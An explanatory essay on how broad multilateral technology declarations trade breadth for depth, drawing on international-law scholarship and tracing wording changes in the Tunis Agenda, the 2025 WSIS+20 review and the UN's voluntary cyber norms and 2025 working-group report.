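# What broad multilateral technology declarations keep and what they dilute

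## What a declaration commits states to, and why many signatures may weaken it

In international declarations on technology, many states set out shared aims or promises without taking on legal duties. Governments have written them about the internet, state behaviour in cyberspace, human cloning, modified organisms and biological weapons. Since a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, they have also written them about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A declaration is quick to produce by diplomatic standards, and it can win the support of nearly every government. Critics say governments support declarations because they require nothing of them, but the record is more mixed than that.

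### Treaties, declarations and consensus

A treaty is a written agreement that creates duties under international law for the states that join it. A government normally signs first, which ends the negotiations, but the state is bound only when it ratifies the treaty, usually with its legislature's consent. A declaration is a political promise that states do not ratify. A state that breaks it may damage its reputation, but other states cannot take that state to court for doing so.

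A text's title is a weak guide to whether it binds states. A resolution is a formal decision of a body such as the United Nations General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on technology are recommendations, whereas the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member. For practical purposes, an Assembly resolution, an agreed report of a UN working group and the closing statement of a summit are all declarations, because many states support them but they place no state under a legal duty.

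The General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, but most negotiations on technology run by consensus, which means that the chair declares a text adopted when no participating state objects. In practice, this lets any one state block a sentence. States often work by consensus even where the rules allow a vote. Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* reprints counts from a database of international environmental regimes, the sets of rules and bodies through which states manage a shared problem. Unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of the entries and the working rule in 79%, so states that could outvote a reluctant state often chose not to.

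Scholars of international law use the contrast between hard and soft law to study why a government that wants something done would settle for a text that binds nobody. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave an account in 2000, which Koremenos (2014) takes up, in which soft law has weaker obligations, less precise wording and less delegation, meaning the handing of interpretation or enforcement to a third party such as a court. These are matters of degree and vary separately, so a treaty can be so vague that it is effectively soft law, and a non-binding text can be quite precise.

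States with different interests can more easily agree on a soft text. Soft texts also avoid several burdens of specific obligations that Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) list in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*: the expense of changing domestic law and practice, the loss of freedom to respond to surprises, and the damage to a government's reputation if it later backs out. Precise wording also shows who gains and who loses, which can start a quarrel that vaguer wording would have delayed. Surprises are the biggest concern with a new technology. A government that cannot predict how a rule on AI models will burden it in five years has a decent reason to make a soft promise first and learn before binding itself. It may also simply want the credit without the burden, and the text alone seldom shows which motive it had.

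### The verbs, and four questions to put to a sentence

Diplomats argue over verbs because the verb carries most of a sentence's force. The usual ones run from strong to weak as follows.

| Verb | What it does in a text |
|---|---|
| shall | States a duty. It is the standard verb of treaties, and drafters of non-binding texts normally avoid it. |
| commit to | Gives a promise in the state's own name, political rather than legal. |
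| will | Announces an intended course of action; drafters often pick it because it is not "shall". |
| recognise | Agrees that something is true or important, with no act to follow. |
| take note of | Records that a document or an opinion exists; in UN practice it signals neither approval nor disapproval. |

The ranking holds only if the rest of the sentence is equal. A state that "commits to considering" a measure has promised less than one that "will publish" a document by March, and "as appropriate" or "on a voluntary basis" can remove the force of almost any verb. As Koremenos reports, the lawyer Oscar Schachter noted in 1977 that readers often take imprecise or very general wording as a sign that states did not mean to bind themselves. Drafters therefore gain little from a firm verb if its object is vague.

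Four questions help show what a sentence in a declaration commits states to, given its verb and qualifiers: who acts, what do they do, by when, and who checks? A sentence that answers the first two is an operative commitment. If it also includes a deadline and a check, outsiders can hold a government to it. The same questions apply to a text on domain names and a text on pathogens, so they allow comparison across fields that otherwise have little in common.

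A declaration might say, "Each participating state commits to open at least two AI models developed on its territory to testing by outside experts by 31 December 2028, and the secretariat will publish a list of the tests every January." This invented sentence specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. It also gives the job of checking to the secretariat, the permanent staff that serves the agreement. On 1 January 2029 a journalist could say which governments had kept their word. A second invented sentence, "Participants recognise the importance of cooperation on the testing of AI models, as appropriate," only expresses an opinion. It requires no act, so there can be no deadline, nothing to check and no way for a government to break it.

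A draft usually weakens from the first sentence to the second through several small edits. One delegation asks for "states in a position to do so" in place of "each participating state". Another finds the date unrealistic and proposes "in a timely manner". A third is uneasy about a published list and prefers "voluntary exchange of information". Each edit sounds reasonable during the negotiation, but after all of them nobody can tell whether a given state has kept the promise. Dilution here means the loss of an actor, an act, a deadline or a check, either between a draft and the final text or between one text and its successor.

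### Why breadth may cost depth

A sentence can pass all four questions and still change nothing if states promise only what they were going to do anyway. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the standard treatment of this problem. It defines a treaty's depth as how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues replied with an analogy. A school board member cuts rehearsals, finds no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that kept them, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Likewise, states choose which treaties to write, and they may comply because they choose ones that are easy to keep.

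In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%, and the only thing that keeps either to a deal is the other's threat to raise its tariffs again for a while. A cut of 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, no cut larger than about 37% will hold, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A declaration has no formal punishment, so on this reasoning it should hold only close to the status quo, unless states enforce it informally. Downs and colleagues allow for informal enforcement, as when a state links one issue to another or retaliates alone. They also concede that the arms treaties of the late Cold War and just after made deep cuts without any enforcement clause, but they doubt how much of the cuts the treaties caused, since the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the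 weapons was collapsing.

The number of states matters because of the rule of consensus. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, formulated the law of the least ambitious programme in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Under this law, if every significant party must agree and the parties judge a measure only on its own merits, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party", as Hovi and Sprinz quote it. Both conditions matter, because a reluctant government may accept more if others pay it or offer it something on another issue, or if it finds itself alone. Hovi and Sprinz describe how Britain, the least ambitious party to a European directive on pollution from large power plants, conceded in the 1980s after other governments had compensated its former allies.

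Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution programme among the sea's coastal states, as a cautionary case. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept rising. Downs and colleagues are more careful than many who cite them about whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and including everyone, a question they answer with "We do not know."

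Suppose five states are willing to accept at most 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 outside evaluations of their AI models a year, where an outside evaluation is a test by experts who do not work for the developer. If they must write one rule that applies equally to every member, it can require no more evaluations than the most reluctant member will accept, which here is zero.

| Members of the agreement | Evaluations per member | Total |
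|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0 |
| The upper four | 2 | 8 |
| The upper three | 4 | 12 |
| The upper two | 6 | 12 |
| The most willing state alone | 8 | 8 |

With every state as a member, the total is zero. Each departure lets the remaining states agree to stricter rules, but the total rises only up to a point and then falls, because a strict rule for one state covers very little. Groups of three and two members both give a total of 12, so which is better depends on whether one cares more about coverage or about rigour in a few places.

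### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the supposed trade-off comes from assuming that all members must set their policy at the same level. A 1998 voting model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom makes this assumption. Eleven states vote on one pollution limit. If all of them are members, the limit is the one preferred by the sixth most ambitious state. If only the five most ambitious join, it is the one preferred by the third, so excluding the less ambitious states produces a stricter limit. Gilligan objects that two states that have already agreed to keep a shared sea clean have no reason to pollute more because a third has joined. Their extra pollution does nothing to win over the third state, which cares about its own limit.

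If each of the five states in the example commits to its own level, the total is 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20. The trade-off disappears because no state holds another back.

Gilligan's own model goes further, because in it the ambitious states cut pollution more when the laggard joins. Without a treaty, four of his states would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, six in all. A treaty among the first four reduces the world total to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2. In the larger treaty the fifth state gives up only a third of its emissions, while three of the others emit 0.11 units each, compared with 0.33 in the smaller one. The fifth state's cut benefits everyone, so the others now gain more than they need to be willing to sign, and whichever state drafts the proposal can ask more of them.

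The weak point is that the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' efforts without contributing. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that if any invited state refuses, no treaty forms in that round and bargaining continues, but admits that this is a limitation. Real governments can stay away, and under consensus they can also stay in the negotiations and sign once the sentence they dislike has been removed.

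A declaration usually has the same wording for every state, and Gilligan expects a trade-off between breadth and depth when all members must share a single policy. Gilligan's clearest example of such a policy is the European currency union, which has one money supply for every member. Diplomats can avoid this condition by attaching national pledges to a common text, with each state writing in its own number, much as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set different targets for different countries, but this takes more work. Thompson and Verdier describe a similar choice in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. Offering all states the same agreement wastes incentives because compliance costs differ between them, while tailoring separate agreements multiplies negotiating costs.

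The total of 20 counts evaluations but ignores where they take place. If the companies that train the most capable models are in the one country that accepts none, 20 evaluations a year elsewhere will miss the systems that prompted the negotiation. Underdal refined his law in 1998 to meet a related point, that only pivotal parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without, hold a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz add that size alone does not settle who is pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol entered into force after the United States had repudiated it. With safety testing, though, the location of the developers comes close to settling it. A small group of willing states can make deep commitments, but the value of those commitments depends on whether the group includes the pivotal states.

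### What consensus protects

Consensus rules can help the most enthusiastic party as well as reluctant ones. If a measure stays in force until all agree to drop it, a single party can keep it in place. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the economic sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member could have blocked them at the start, and afterwards any permanent member could block their removal. The wording of a standing document is protected in the same way. This protection is much weaker where states write a new declaration at every meeting, because they must all agree to the old wording again, and the alternative to agreement is often no text at all.

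The order in which proposals are considered also matters. If every party would prefer either of two versions of a text to no agreement, the version considered last tends to win, because rejecting it would mean leaving with nothing. Hovi and Sprinz show that an ambitious proposal can prevail this way under strict unanimity. This gives some power to a chair who holds back a final draft until the last night.

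### What the environmental treaties show

Bernauer and colleagues tested the theory on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every state, and counted the ratifications each had received by 2006. They coded each text for the presence or absence of quantified targets, monitoring, enforcement, financial or technological assistance, a dispute settlement procedure, and a secretariat. They then estimated how each feature was associated with the number of ratifications, controlling for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

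Specific targets were associated with 30% fewer ratifications, much as the trade-off would predict. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Dispute settlement was associated with 29% more ratifications, and assistance reserved for developing countries with about 650% more, by far the largest effect. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, treaties with their own secretariat had 34% fewer ratifications than treaties with none. They suspect that such treaties are more ambitious. They conclude that governments do not always have to weaken a treaty to get many countries to join.

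That is encouraging, but Bernauer and colleagues say that monitoring clauses in environmental treaties may be mostly nominal, and a check without force would not deter states from joining. The test also misses dilution during negotiations, because it covers only texts that states had already agreed on. If one delegation had a strict clause struck out, the data show only a treaty without that clause. For other fields, the finding suggests that a drafter who has to give up a specific number may still be able to keep the monitoring clause, and that an offer of help may attract more signatures than softer wording would.

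The trade-off between breadth and depth may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it is present when a large and varied group of states makes its first trade agreement, and they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, narrow agreements are deep and long-lived, while broad ones are shallow and soon lapse, and a group that starts small can grow large over time. On either view, whether further agreements follow matters more than how shallow the first one is.

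### How a promise becomes a duty

Hardening, the change of a voluntary promise into a legal duty, happens by two routes. The first is a treaty, in which states negotiate a binding version of a promise from a declaration. Sometimes they do so because the declaration contained a built-in mandate, a clause that requires later negotiations on a stated subject. A general treaty can also lead to a stricter one. Bernauer and colleagues point out that the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no specific reduction targets, but the Montreal Protocol that followed it did. The treaty route is slow, and it reopens the promise to the bargaining that weakened it the first time.

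The other route is national law, or European Union law for the Union's members. A legislature writes the promise into a statute, with a regulator to check compliance and penalties for breaches. No foreign government has to consent, so the least enthusiastic state has no veto. The promise that states made to each other usually becomes a duty on companies. But a statute binds only those within one jurisdiction, and the next parliament can repeal it. It is also hard to prove that the declaration caused the statute, because a legislature that copies a sentence from an international text might have passed something similar anyway. Downs and colleagues found the same difficulty in judging the depth of a treaty.

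Soft law does not always develop into hard law. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats the two as alternatives, complements and antagonists, but hopeful accounts leave out the antagonism. A government that dislikes a treaty can sponsor a rival declaration with looser wording and cite it instead.

Many declarations also create a permanent meeting, such as the Internet Governance Forum, which came out of the Tunis Agenda of 2005. A clause that founds a meeting can do very well on the four questions, since it names who convenes the meeting, when, and who reports back. But it secures only the meeting itself, and no government has to treat its networks, laboratories or AI developers any differently because its officials attend once a year. Any benefit comes later and indirectly, as officials get to know each other and a secretariat keeps records, which makes the next agreement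 easier to negotiate. Meetings also tend to last, because under consensus everyone must agree to close one down, so a forum can run for decades while the promises made alongside it lapse.

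## Internet governance: from the Tunis Agenda of 2005 to the United Nations review of 2025

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations conference held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Its official subject was how poorer countries could share in the benefits of computers and networks. Delegates also argued at length about who should run the Internet, and especially about the power the United States government had over it.

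That power concerned the domain name system, which converts names such as un.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. The system depends on a master list of endings, from .com to the two-letter codes of countries. From 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, managed the list under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce. The department had to approve any change to the list, and no other government had a comparable role.

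Some governments wanted states to take charge through a UN body. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sees the summit as initially a hostile response to arrangements the Internet's own community had set up between 1996 and 2000. The United States, Europe, business and civil society groups defended the multi-stakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society all take part and none is in charge. Their case was weaker because one government had the final say over the master list.

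The Geneva meeting settled neither this question nor how to pay for networks in poor countries. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, writes in CircleID's *WSIS+20* that governments gave each problem to a working group before the second meeting. The group on governance proposed a discussion forum but left open what role governments should play.

The *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) includes language supporting both sides of the dispute over government control of the Internet. Paragraph 35 calls policy authority over Internet-related public issues "the sovereign right of States", and paragraph 68 gives all governments an equal role. Paragraph 55, however, recognizes that the existing arrangements, in which the private sector leads day-to-day operations, have worked well. The Internet Governance Project calls this a compromise that hid the conflict, and argues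 that nobody could keep the roles of governments and the private sector apart in practice. Whether to allow a new domain ending, for instance, is a technical decision that can also be political.

### Three promises from Tunis

Three promises in the agenda show how differently clauses in one declaration can fare. The table puts the four questions to each.

| Promise | Who acts | What they do | By when | Who checks |
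|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum (paragraphs 72 to 78) | The UN Secretary-General | Convene a forum with a twelve-point mandate | Second quarter of 2006 | The Secretary-General reports to UN members and advises within five years on whether to continue |
| Enhanced cooperation (paragraphs 69 to 71) | The Secretary-General and unnamed "relevant organizations" | Start a process; its content is undefined | End of March 2006 | The same organisations report every year |
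| Digital Solidarity Fund (paragraph 28) | Nobody; contributions are voluntary | Nothing; governments "welcome" the fund | No date | Nobody |

The Internet Governance Forum did best. It first met in Athens at the end of October 2006, a few months late, and has met every year since. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* records that governments renewed its mandate in 2010 and 2015. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have formed around it. States could accept such a precise clause because the forum had so little power. Under paragraph 77 it has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution, makes no binding decisions and stays out of technical operations. It may make recommendations "where appropriate", but it mostly hosts discussions.

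Governments unhappy with the US role got enhanced cooperation instead of a new UN body. The clause was meant to enable governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their responsibilities in international public policy on the Internet, but not in day-to-day technical matters. On paper it passes most of the test, since it has an official to start the process, a date and yearly reports. But nobody wrote down what the cooperation involved. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation a phrase searching for an institution* points out that no text identified a venue or a remedy through which a state could show that others had denied it equality. A background paper by the ITU (2013), the UN's telecommunications agency, said the forum and enhanced cooperation were generally recognised as two distinct processes, so on that view the forum's meetings did not fulfil the promise either.

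The ten-year review of the summit, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2015, asked for a working group to recommend how to implement enhanced cooperation. The group, the second to try, met from 2016 to 2018 under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development but could not agree on recommendations. In 2025 the G77, a large coalition of developing countries that often negotiates together with China, proposed stating that progress had been "blocked" for twenty years. The Internet Governance Project thinks there was never anything workable to implement, because the promise rests on a separate role for governments that does not exist in practice. Either way, the vague wording that let both sides sign in 2005 gave neither a specific commitment or a meaningful deadline to hold the other to.

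The Digital Solidarity Fund failed on all four questions. Governments praised the existing voluntary fund and said it would complement other funding, but none promised to pay into it. According to Kleinwächter, it ended in 2009. The Internet Governance Project calls it "an abject failure" at expanding connections in Africa. Unlike the assistance clauses that Bernauer and colleagues studied, paragraph 28 was only an appeal to donors.

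The share of people online grew anyway, from just over 15% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded the twenty-year review. The Internet Governance Project attributes at least 90% of this development to commercial, social and private effort, but does not show how it reached the figure. The gap between countries is still wide, with 94% of people online in rich countries and 23% in the poorest.

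### A treaty that divided the members, and a change made elsewhere

Governments that wanted a larger role also sought a binding text. In December 2012 the ITU held the World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how national telephone networks connect and pay one another. The revision added articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use these articles to justify controlling what people send over the Internet. Delegates also attached a non-binding resolution that repeated the Tunis sentence about the equal role of all governments.

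At the conference, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. The United States, Britain, Canada and most other Western countries did not, and the 1988 text continued to govern their relations with the signatories. The majority kept the disputed sentences, which consensus would have required it to drop, and lost the objectors, including the home states of most of the large Internet companies. The attempt to write binding rules therefore created duties only for governments that mostly favoured them already.

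The original grievance ended outside the summit process. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would stop supervising the domain name system, on condition that no government-led or intergovernmental body replaced it. Its contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016, and ICANN now answers to a community of companies, engineers, users and governments. A decade of complaints at UN meetings and the 2013 disclosures about US surveillance probably made the old role harder to keep, but nothing in the Geneva or Tunis texts required the change. The US government, which alone had the power to make it, did so on terms that ruled out what many of the complainants had wanted. The Internet Governance Project points out that the 2025 outcome document does not formally recognize the change.

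### Six texts in four months

The twenty-year review, usually called WSIS+20, is unusually well documented. The ambassadors of Kenya and Albania led the drafting and published the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025) on 29 August, *WSIS+20 Rev1* (2025) on 7 November and *WSIS+20 Rev2* (2025) on 3 December. Companies and civil society groups could comment on these drafts, but only governments were present when line-by-line talks began on 9 December.

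By 11 December, most of the draft's 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which mark disputed wording. The two ambassadors then sent round *WSIS+20 Rev3* (2025) under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. A few governments objected to a total of 55 paragraphs, and the United States said that it could not support the document. *WSIS+20 Rev4* (2025), dated 13 December, also failed to win agreement, as Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain, also reports. The president of the General Assembly then put together a final version overnight and presented it as ministers were arriving. Governments had no time to negotiate another, so they could accept that text or have none. Hovi and Sprinz's point about the advantage of the proposal considered last applies here.

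Most of the dispute was over the role of governments in the Internet Governance Forum. In its edits to the zero draft (2025), the G77 reserved its position on making the forum permanent and proposed that governments take decisions on digital cooperation within existing UN bodies. It also changed "welcome" to "note" where the draft praised the forum's growth. According to the Internet Governance Project, some states in the group wanted a separate forum for governments only. Kleinwächter describes a related plan for a governmental track inside the existing forum, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations, which supporters of the multi-stakeholder model would not accept. He writes that by December nobody opposed making the forum permanent. The G77 may have withheld its consent to trade it for concessions, though the drafts alone are not enough to establish this.

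| Text | Date in 2025 | What the forum should do about governments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, Rev1 and Rev2 | 29 August to 3 December | Broaden the participation of governments and others from developing countries; no separate part for governments |
| Rev3 | 11 December | Consider a segment for dialogue between governments and other groups, and report on progress |
| Rev4 | 13 December | Work on establishing a segment for dialogue among governments, open to all stakeholders |
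| Final text | 17 December | Work on establishing and facilitating a dialogue among governments, with all stakeholders taking part |

States seeking a larger role for governments gained ground between Rev3 and Rev4, because a dialogue with other groups became a dialogue among governments, and "considering" became "working on establishing". Rev4 also dropped the request to report on progress. The last version removed the word "segment" too. A segment would have been a fixed part of the programme and could in time have acquired its own agenda and conclusions, whereas a dialogue might be only one session. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), an assessment by a civil society organisation, leaves open whether the dialogue will add anything to the track that the forum already runs for parliamentarians.

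Judged by the four questions, the compromise is weak. The forum has to act, but it could keep "working on" establishing something until the next review in 2035 without breaking its commitment. The compromise sets no date. The only check is the general report that the forum must already submit each year on its working methods to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

Other wording changed with less attention:

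- The zero draft had states "reject models of state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". The G77 put "state-controlled" in brackets, and the whole rejection was gone by Rev1. A call for cooperation against fragmentation survived.
- Up to Rev3, states "reaffirm" the approach to AI and to data governance in the Global Digital Compact, a UN text of 2024. From Rev4 they "note the approaches", a step down that took two days.
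- The zero draft asked for a yearly report on progress. From Rev2 onwards the report comes every two years.
- Rev3 listed misinformation and disinformation among the online harms that states must urgently counter. The final text omits them from that list, although a milder paragraph on the subject remains.
- The zero draft named whistleblowers and human rights defenders among the people to protect. The final text mentions only journalists, media workers and "other civil society actors".

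Not every change weakened the text. Under the zero draft, states were to refrain from "undue restrictions, such as Internet shutdowns", and the other examples were unlawful surveillance and online censorship. The final paragraph drops censorship, but it also drops "undue", so the appeal against shutdowns no longer has that qualifier. The appeal is addressed only to "all Member States and stakeholders" and includes no way to check compliance.

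### What governments settled about money

At the New York negotiations, the G77 wanted a new financial mechanism for digital development. The United States opposed one, and the European Union preferred to make better use of existing channels. The zero draft did not include a task force on the subject, but later drafts asked the Secretary-General to consider setting one up. The second revision tied the task force to existing mandates and resources, according to CADE's *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025).

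In the final text, governments invite the ITU to form an internal task force that will assess the gaps, make concrete recommendations and report in 2027. This operative commitment has a date and a body to receive the result. In that respect it is firmer than anything the 2005 agenda offered on the solidarity fund, but it secures only a report. Kleinwächter calls it a very weak proposal because the ITU has been analysing such gaps for more than thirty years. The task force must also monitor financial commitments, but the outcome document contains hardly any.

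The text on the forum's own budget changed in a similar way. The zero draft only invited the Secretary-General to make proposals about future funding. Rev2 added a deadline, the end of the Assembly's eightieth session in September 2026, and specified "a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions". By Rev4, governments had kept the deadline but removed the mix, which would have committed them to a share of the cost. CADE notes that the forum was running entirely on money from outside the regular UN budget.

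### What consensus covered

The General Assembly adopted the document without a vote on 17 December 2025. The result had been in doubt until that afternoon. After Rev3 the United States had signalled that it would probably call a vote, and a group of leading US technology organisations had written to the State Department in support of the forum. The US delegation, which spoke last, distanced itself from many paragraphs and rejected every reference to gender, climate and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

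Other governments did much the same on a smaller scale. Kleinwächter lists objections from Argentina on disinformation and hate speech, Ukraine on the paragraph against unilateral sanctions, and Saudi Arabia and Nigeria on gender-based violence. He also notes Iran's regret that the text had no strong paragraph on enhanced cooperation. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a summary of the closing debate, reports that the G77 regretted the absence of common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that richer states should carry more of the burden. A government that has distanced itself from a paragraph can later say it never accepted it, so support for any single sentence may be much narrower than the absence of a vote suggests.

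The language on enhanced cooperation barely changed across the six texts. Every version reaffirms that Internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", and recalls the working group that had failed in 2018. None includes the G77's sentence about obstruction. Governments agree easily on old language because they have all accepted it before, and here each side could keep its own reading of it.

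### Victory or absorption

In paragraph 99, the Assembly made the forum permanent, with a secretariat in the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The clause opens with "We decide", and because the Assembly controls the UN's own organisation, the decision needed no further action by any government to take effect.

The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open Internet, welcomed the decision. Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, called it "a significant victory" and a recognition of what had made the Internet succeed. Rosas argued that a lasting mandate lets the forum's community plan for the long term, including its finances. Kleinwächter is also encouraged, and counts 51 references to stakeholders or the multi-stakeholder approach in the 127 paragraphs of the 2025 text, against 22 in the 122 paragraphs of the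 Tunis Agenda. The count shows that multi-stakeholder vocabulary has prevailed, but it is weaker evidence that other stakeholders have gained power, since the same governments kept them all out of the negotiating room.

The Internet Governance Project had instead proposed, in June 2025, ending the WSIS process and making the forum permanent but independent, alongside ICANN and the other institutions that the Internet's own community had created. In its view, the Assembly has brought the forum inside the intergovernmental system and made it a function of the UN bureaucracy. It observes that states seeking more control saw this as a step towards enhanced cooperation, while supporters of the multi-stakeholder model hoped that it would draw in governments, and after them the big technology companies. Even so, the group does not dislike the governmental dialogue, because governments that talk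 among themselves inside the forum and then discuss their positions with everyone else are behaving as one group of stakeholders among several.

The decision of December 2025 changed less than the word "absorbed" suggests. The Secretary-General had convened the Internet Governance Forum from the beginning, and the Assembly wrote of a "continued" secretariat. The Internet Society's victory was also partly defensive, because the forum became permanent but gained no authority beyond what it had in 2006. Permanence still matters. The old mandate had to be renewed by agreement every five or ten years, and a reluctant government could ask for something in return. Now the forum continues unless governments agree to close it.

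Governments that dislike the forum may still have leverage through its funding. Paragraph 99 promises "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures", and under those procedures member states settle the budget, usually by consensus. If the forum moves onto the regular budget, these governments can press for cuts every year without proposing to abolish it. If it stays on voluntary contributions, it will depend on its donors, much as the Digital Solidarity Fund did.

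## State behaviour in cyberspace: eleven voluntary norms and the report of 2025

Governments spy on each other's computer networks and sometimes disrupt or damage them. Russia raised the subject in the UN General Assembly in 1998, and states have argued since about which limits to accept. They do so in the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, separately from the talks on who runs the Internet. Russia and its allies want a treaty. The United States and most other Western governments hold that existing international law covers digital attacks. They would rather work out how it applies and add voluntary norms, which set shared expectations for state behaviour but create no legal duty.

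### From twenty experts to every state

The Assembly first gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, a small body whose members come from selected governments, meet in private and report by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six such groups since 2004. Four of them agreed on a report, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. In 2013 the experts accepted that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of digital technology. In 2015 a group from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms. That December the Assembly called on all 193 UN members to be guided by the report.

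The next group, of 25 experts, broke up in June 2017 without a report. Western experts wanted to state in the report that a country may defend itself against a digital attack serious enough to count as an armed attack, and that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, also limits digital operations. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that some governments seemed to want to act there without any constraint. Because the group worked by consensus, the dispute blocked the whole report. The 2015 norms remained in place because they did not have to be agreed again.

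In December 2018 the Assembly voted to create two rival bodies. The United States sponsored a sixth group of experts, and Russia sponsored an open-ended working group, meaning one that any member state may join. Both issued consensus reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the eleven norms. The working group's members could not agree on ideas for new norms or for a treaty, so its chair set these ideas out in a separate summary that states did not have to endorse.

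### Three norms and the four questions

Under norm (f), the best known, no state should carry out or knowingly support unlawful digital activity that deliberately damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies, or stops it from serving the public. Under norm (c), a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for digital acts that break international law. Under norm (h), a state should respond to other states' requests for help with attacks on their critical infrastructure, and to requests to curb attacks coming from its own territory.

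Under the remaining eight norms, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, exchange information on criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, keep supply chains secure, report software flaws responsibly, and avoid harming other countries' computer emergency teams.

| Norm | Who acts | What they do | By when | Who checks |
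|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Territory | Every state | Does not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful digital acts | At all times | Nobody |
| (f) Infrastructure | Every state | Does not carry out or knowingly support unlawful digital activity that deliberately damages critical infrastructure | At all times | Nobody |
| (h) Help | Every state that receives a request | Responds to "appropriate requests" for assistance or for action against an attack | When asked, with no time limit | Nobody |

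The three norms specify both an actor and an act, which many sentences in the Tunis Agenda do not. A norm of restraint applies all the time, so it does not need a deadline. The lack of any check on compliance matters much more, because no body receives complaints and a victim has to work out for itself who attacked it and then persuade others.

The wording of norm (f) also limits it to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it excludes operations that the law allows, such as some attacks in wartime. States repeated in 2025 that norms do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law", according to the text in Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025). The norm is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, because it rules out only what was already unlawful. It may still be useful because governments disagree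 about which hostile acts short of force break the law, and a victim can cite the norm against damaging a power grid without first winning that argument.

### Four versions of the 2025 report

The Assembly set up a second open-ended working group for 2021 to 2025. Its chair, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, issued a Zero Draft and a revision, Rev1, before the last session opened on 7 July 2025. Rev2 followed that week and cut the text from 45 pages to 28, by Digital Watch's count. States adopted a fourth version by consensus on 11 July.

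| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | "Exclusively" peaceful purposes | Peaceful purposes, and use consistent with international law | United States, Canada, Australia, Italy, Brazil, El Salvador |
| Critical infrastructure | A list of sectors, such as health and energy | No list; each state decides what is critical | Russia |
| Commercial spyware | Proposals for safeguards and oversight | Steps to keep trade and use lawful | Iran, which wanted to discuss oversight later |
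| Protecting civilians | Reference to a Red Cross conference resolution | No reference | Russia, which denied that the work had consensus |
| Use of force | A test for when a digital operation counts as force | No test | Russia, Cuba, Iran |
| Talks on international law | A thematic group of their own | One group covering all subjects | United States, European Union, Australia, China |
| Practical checklist for the norms | Adoption | Further discussion | Russia, Iran |

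Most of the attributions come from Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, which covered the session daily. Both sides asked for deletions, and several governments lost text they had supported when a state that usually voted with them objected to it.

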